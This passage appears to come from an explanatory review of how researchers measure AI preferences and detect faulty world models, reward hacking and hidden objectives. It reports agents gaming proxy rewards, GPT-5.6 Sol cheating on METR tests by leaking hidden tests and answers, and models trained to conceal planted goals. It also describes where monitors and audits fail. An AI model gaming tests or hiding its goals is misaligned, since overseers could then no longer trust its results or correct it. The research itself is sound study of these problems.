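In another test, some of the measured values depended on predictions. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in which each of two starting situations could lead to a good or a bad ending. For example, the good ending might have a 70% chance from the first situation and a 20% chance from the second. Larger models tended to value the starting situations by their likely endings, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. A single list of utilities can therefore mix things a model favours for themselves with things it favours for their usual results, like the keys in the chest game.

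GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have developed value systems, which developers should learn to control directly. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, which shows that the activity contains information about the utilities but not that this information guides behaviour.

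*Incoherent Values?* (2026) objects that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test. It uses 100 "ladders" of similar outcomes that improve from one rung to the next, and compares each rung with the same 30 statements. In an invented example, the rungs might be a town getting a poor, decent or excellent library. If a model has coherent values, a better library should win at least as many comparisons as a worse one. The models failed this test often enough that the paper questions whether their values are coherent, and reasoning seemed to help more than model size. Both sets of results could be correct, because a model can rank 500 unrelated outcomes consistently and still mishandle small changes to one of them.

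A separate objection is that the preferences may not affect anything else the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the choice experiment with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. A panel of other language models compared pairs of entries without seeing what was at stake.

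| First entry, compared with second | First entry judged better |
|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model prefers, or one it disprefers | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort, or no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful, or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with an uncertainty range of 48.7% to 53.6%. The effort instruction shows that the models could have written better entries and that the judges would have noticed.

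This is strong evidence that the measured preferences don't work as incentives in this setting, but there are two possible explanations. The models may have no preferences beyond the choice questions. Or they may have them but doubt that a sponsor who exists only in a prompt is real, and so have little reason to try harder. The models did worse work when the outcome was harmful, even though that outcome was just as fictional, which counts against the second explanation. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so the models may react this way whether or not they believe the story. An experiment that also varied how believable the sponsor was could help distinguish the two explanations.

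Preferences inferred from behaviour in a task may be more useful than answers to abstract questions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain outcomes and estimated from those choices how they traded one outcome against another. These estimates described the models' later actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated did. But the estimates apply to a particular task, so they don't show that a model has the same values across tasks.

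The same inconsistency matters when developers use a language model to work out what a *person* wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much someone would pay for various items and how much they would pay to swap one for another. If a person would pay $30 for an umbrella and $20 for a hat, they should pay up to $10 to swap the hat for the umbrella. The models' answers didn't fit together in this way, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can summarise them faithfully. Suppose a model gives those two prices but says the person would pay only $4 for the swap. A shopping agent would then accept a $7 exchange fee if it relied on the prices, but refuse it if it relied on the swap answer.

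## How are mismatches detected while a system runs?

Replaying an agent's decisions or probing its activations takes an engineer's time, so nobody can do it for every delivery. While a system runs, people mostly compare numbers they already have. They can compare the forecast with what happened, the forecast with the preference distribution, and the outcome with what somebody wanted, and each comparison can reveal a different fault.

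### Ten deliveries, three faults

Suppose the delivery robot makes ten trips with a preference of 0.9 for success, which its designers define as a parcel on the recipient's office desk.

| Forecast of success | Successes in ten trips | Risk (nats) | Where the customer wanted the parcel | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0 | Office desk | World model |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.75 | Office desk | Poor plan, or a goal out of reach |
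| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | At home | Preference |

If a forecast of 0.9 were right, the probability of four or fewer successes in ten would be about 0.00015, so the world model is probably wrong. The robot's score doesn't show this, because the forecast equals the preference and the risk stays at zero even while most of the parcels go astray. Learning would correct the forecast, but slowly. If the 0.9 came from 90 successes in 100 trips, adding four successes in ten trips lowers it only to 94 in 110, or about 0.85. An alarm can alert an engineer to check the lift long before the forecast becomes accurate.

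With a forecast of 0.4, four successes are unsurprising, since the probability of four or fewer is 0.63. The world model seems fine, but its forecast is far from the preference. The engineer can look at the other policies to find out why. If the ramp has a risk of 0.017, the robot failed to choose a much better plan. If every policy has a high risk, either the goal is out of reach or the robot is wrong about routes it has never tried. Comparing forecasts with the preference requires no outcomes, so it can stop a bad trip before it starts. The engineer should also check the direction of the gap, because a forecast that is better than the preference also adds risk, and even a policy that is certain to succeed has a risk of 0.105.

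In the last row, the forecast, record and preference all agree. The customer works from home and wanted the parcel there, but nothing inside the robot represents that, so no internal signal can reveal it and somebody has to ask her. If 30% of recipients are unhappy, ten phone calls have a 97% chance of reaching at least one of them. If only 2% are unhappy, the chance is 18%, and it takes 149 calls to raise it to 95%.

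All three comparisons depend on reliable inputs. The cleaning robot that taped a photograph over its lens would have a forecast that perfectly matched its record, because both are about what the camera sees. A working sensor can also look faulty if the goal has biased the forecast, as with the robot arm that misjudged its own position.

### Setting a threshold on prediction error

If one in ten deliveries is expected to fail, a single failure should not raise an alarm. Engineers therefore need a threshold, which they often set using *conformal prediction*. They record the highest error in each of several normal runs, then choose a threshold that only a small share of such runs would exceed. *SAFE* (2025) does this for robots controlled by networks that turn images and instructions into movements. It lets the threshold vary during a run and guarantees that at most a chosen share of successful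 runs will trigger an alarm. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector can meet it and still miss most failures.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, applied conformal prediction to a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. They trained a world model only on runs that went well, then tested its prediction error and its uncertainty about the next state as scores for detecting failures. With thresholds meant to pass 85% of normal runs, prediction error classified 87.9% of test runs correctly, and uncertainty classified 92.0% correctly. An older method, which measures how badly a network reconstructs its input, classified 61.0% correctly.

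The test set had only seven normal runs and nine failures, so these figures are rough. The threshold came from seven other normal runs, which limits how strict it can be. Even if it is set at the highest of those seven scores, a new normal run can still have a one in eight chance of exceeding it. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 1% would require at least 99 normal runs. At a 15% rate, a robot that makes 40 runs a day could raise six false alarms daily. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the old ones, so it can fail if the hardware wears or the environment changes, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge.

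These scores measure unfamiliarity. In one recording, the model's uncertainty rose sharply before the robot dropped a cable, as an operator would want. But it also rose during harmless abandoned attempts to grab the cable, which were rare in the training data. Ward and colleagues warn that a new background colour could trigger an alarm too. A robot that does the wrong job in a familiar way, like the one that delivers to an empty office, would not trigger an alarm.

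Detection also depends on which predictions are checked. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, a model-based reinforcement learning agent, on a simulated running task. Errors in predicting reward were small and nearly the same at every size, but errors in predicting how actions change the body's movement varied, and agents with larger errors of this kind earned less reward (a rank correlation of −0.90). The largest model was among the best at predicting reward but the worst at predicting the effects of actions, and its performance collapsed. The evidence covers only five related models on one task, but it suggests that an operator who checks only reward predictions could miss a badly wrong world model.

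### When several models disagree

Prediction error is available only after the robot has acted, but *ensemble disagreement* can give a warning beforehand. Engineers train several models on different samples of the same data and compare their forecasts. Large disagreement indicates that there are too few data. If the lift came seven of the eight times the robot called it, estimates from resampled records will typically differ from 0.875 by about 0.12. With ten times as many calls and the same success rate, they will differ by about 0.04.

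To measure disagreement, a system should compare the models' predicted probabilities rather than outcomes sampled from them. Suppose five models all give the lift a 0.5 probability of coming. They agree completely, but if each one draws a random outcome, some will predict that the lift comes and others that it doesn't. Only a model's ignorance is a reason to distrust its forecast, and *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) objects that the usual measure, the variance of the ensemble's predictions, mixes that ignorance with randomness in the world.

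Planners can use disagreement between models directly. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off an imagined sequence of actions as soon as two models in the ensemble differ by more than a set amount. Without the cut-off, the agent did worse than the one it was supposed to improve, because it exploited the models' mistakes. According to *World Models*, MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward. This makes agents more careful, but the adjusted reward then reflects the forecast's uncertainty as well as what the designers wanted.

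Agreement between models is weaker evidence that they are right than disagreement is that some are wrong. If the lift broke down yesterday, five models trained on last month's trips will all predict that it works. Vakalis found that disagreement was useful for ranking errors near the training data but became less useful further away, where an operator most needs a warning.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on an agent trained to land a simulated spacecraft. They introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way through each episode, leaving 334 steps for detection. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a detector scores a faulty step higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

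| Detector | Average AUROC | Average delay before an alarm (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, using the closest prediction from an ensemble | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Statistics of recent movement | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Running total of deviations (CUSUM) | 0.495 | 145.5 |

The detector with the best ranking was the slowest of the eight to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest error in a set of normal runs. A lower threshold would raise alarms sooner but produce more false ones. When Mittag and colleagues set thresholds to catch 95% of faulty steps, even this detector flagged 38% of normal steps on average. Speed alone doesn't show that a detector is good, since one that raises an alarm immediately on every run has no delay. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) therefore ranks detectors by speed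 only if they catch at least 40% of failures and raise no alarm on at least 40% of successes.

The type of fault mattered more than the choice of detector. Random noise in the observations was almost perfectly detectable (AUROC 0.999). A fault that changed only what the main engine did was hard to detect with any of the eight detectors, even though it is a clear case of a wrong world model, in which an action no longer has its predicted effect. The best AUROC for this fault was 0.636, and the detector that achieved it never raised an alarm. The tests covered one agent in one game, so the ranking may differ elsewhere.

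### Checking after every delivery

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate if an operator runs it once on the robot's record, after a number of trips fixed in advance. Testing after each trip and stopping at the first significant result raises the rate, because every test is another chance for a false alarm, as *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains. In an experiment in Li's *Who Drifted* (2026), a standard test at the 5% level, repeated at every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams where nothing had changed.

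An *e-process* avoids this. The operator starts with a score of 1 and, after each trip, multiplies it by the probability of the result under some alternative, divided by its probability under the forecast. If the forecast is 0.9 and the alternative is 0.5, the factors are:

success: 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56

failure: 0.5 / 0.1 = 5

If the forecast is right, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks it. Suppose the first five trips are a success, a failure, a success and two failures. The score goes from 1 to 0.56, 2.78, 1.54, 7.7 and then 38.6, so the alarm sounds after the fifth trip.

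The score is slow to detect a fault that starts late. After 20 successes in a row, it is down to about 0.000008, and it would take ten consecutive failures to reach 20. CUSUM avoids this by never letting the score fall below its starting value, so two consecutive failures are always enough to reach 20. However, false alarms are then certain to occur eventually, and the operator can control only how far apart they are. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) gives the rule that, for detectors of this kind, a threshold of *b* makes the average wait for a false alarm at least *b* observations. A threshold of 1,000 would make that wait at least 1,000 trips on average, and five consecutive failures would still trigger an alarm.

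CUSUM's poor result in the spacecraft test doesn't contradict this. The method's performance depends on the quantity it adds up, and the robot's operator has an ideal one, a stated probability for a yes-or-no outcome. *E-valuator* (2025) applies the same mathematics to multi-step AI agents, using an automatic checker's scores to decide early whether a run is likely to fail. None of these tests can evaluate the preference, because they only check whether results match a forecast.

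### When the score rises and performance falls

A wrong preference may become visible over time if the agent gets better at earning its written reward (the *proxy*) while the result people wanted (the *true reward*) stops improving or gets worse.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and trained agents of different sizes on each. In one task, the agent controls a car joining a motorway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road, which kept motorway traffic moving quickly but left the car's passengers stuck.

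The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them the drop was sudden, so extrapolating from smaller networks would have given little warning. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks, even for trained agents, so a positive correlation in past data does not make a proxy safe.

Pan and colleagues then tried to detect the bad agents without using the true reward. They gave each detector a trusted agent whose performance was acceptable but unexceptional, and measured how differently the agent under test would act in the same situations. Across five tasks, AUROC ranged from 45.2% to 88.9%, and each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60% on at least one task. With only 10 to 23 agents per task, the exact figures are uncertain. Even with better statistics, the approach could mistake a good agent for a bad one, because an agent that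 has found a cleverer way to shorten journeys will also differ from the trusted agent.

Later work on language models found less regular patterns. A simple way to optimise a proxy is to sample many answers and keep the one the proxy scores highest. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the true reward often rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. Sometimes it fell from the start, and sometimes it stayed flat or dropped and then suddenly recovered. An operator who stopped at the first decline would do well if the reward had risen and then fallen, but would miss the later gain if it was going to recover. The problem was worse when the proxy had learned from less data or from noisier labels.

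In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), models trained on reasoning problems became much more accurate on the training measure while their accuracy on a proper test stagnated or fluctuated. The researchers could see this because they had test results that the training process lacked. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the gap as the proxy reward minus the true reward, but says that nobody can access the true reward directly. Outside a simulation, people have to estimate it from independent checks, such as the phone calls to the robot's customers.

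### Asking an agent whether it will succeed

Language-model agents can state a forecast in words, which makes the forecast easy to compare with the result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Another agent running the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the attempt or after reading the finished code.

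| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate after reading the code | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| AUROC of estimates before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC of estimates after reading the code | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Overconfidence this large would cause a comparison between forecast and preference to miss a mismatch. If the preferred probability of success is 0.9, an agent that expects to succeed 77% of the time calculates a risk of 0.07, but the risk at its real success rate of 22% is 1.29.

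An operator who knows the track record can correct the average estimate. The low AUROC is a worse problem, because the estimates barely distinguish tasks that will succeed from tasks that will fail. Reading the code didn't seem to help, perhaps because plausible code is reassuring, though the differences are within the margin of error. Estimates made during the work didn't help much either, because Claude's confidence fell in 97% of attempts, by similar amounts whether the attempt later succeeded or failed.

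Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs brought its stated confidence closer to the real success rate. For Gemini and Claude, it seemed to lower confidence more on bad code than on good code. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence about equally on both, and a simple statistical correction of the original estimates worked much better.

Newer models still have this problem. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. The average prediction was too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, all three lowered their predictions, but by less than their performance dropped. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) rewarded an agent for stating a confidence that matched its results. In text-based games, the agent's confidence became a useful early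 warning, with no loss of performance. The agent learned which tasks it tends to fail, but there is less evidence that it can tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one.

All of these studies concern forecasts of success. An agent's stated goal is harder to check. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes explicit reward hacking, visible in the model's written reasoning, from implicit hacking, where the model takes a shortcut but writes a plausible solution that hides it. Reading the reasoning can catch only the explicit kind, so the paper looks at how much effort the reasoning took, on the idea that a shortcut needs less.

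### Auditing for hidden objectives

Auditors can also search for an unwanted goal directly, before it does any damage. To test their methods, they need models whose hidden goals are already known. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and then trained not to admit it.

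The auditor, a language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target and then made ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This technique and the method of training some of the targets on documents about their own behaviour came from earlier work by Marks and colleagues (2025).

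Tools that examined the target's internal activations performed worse than the best prompting tools. They helped with some models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but not with models trained on examples of the behaviour and then trained more thoroughly to conceal it. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the auditor could fail to use good evidence produced by a tool.

Even 58% is a generous estimate of what an audit would find in practice. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the test could not measure false alarms, and an auditor allowed ten guesses about a harmless model will presumably make some that sound alarming. However, the auditor was a small model with a limited budget, and a stronger one might do better. Planted behaviours may also differ from goals that arise by accident in training, like those of the agents that ran past the coin.

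### The same runs, three different scores

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

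The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

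| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in every row. The figures differ only because they rest on different judgements about what the task's designers wanted. Those judgements can't be derived from a perfect forecast of whether the model would pass the automatic tests, or from a preference for passing them, since cheating satisfied that preference. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral choice.

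Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether the model can do the work. But the result then depends on how well METR detects cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the violations may be partly due to the task not stating the standard.

An outside judge also has to be independent. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It says it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

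Many companies now use a language model as the outside judge, to grade every answer their product gives. If the grades drop, the product may have got worse, or the judge may have changed after a silent update. To tell which, Li has the current judge regularly grade a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Since the answers never change, a shift in their grades must come from the judge. When Li replaced the judge with a newer version, the method identified the cause in all 60 runs. When he gave the judge stricter instructions, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 240 on another.

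If both alarms sound close together, Li's rule attributes them to the judge, so it can miss a real fault in the product that happens at the same time. The method also can't detect a change in what the customers want, because the human grades are frozen.
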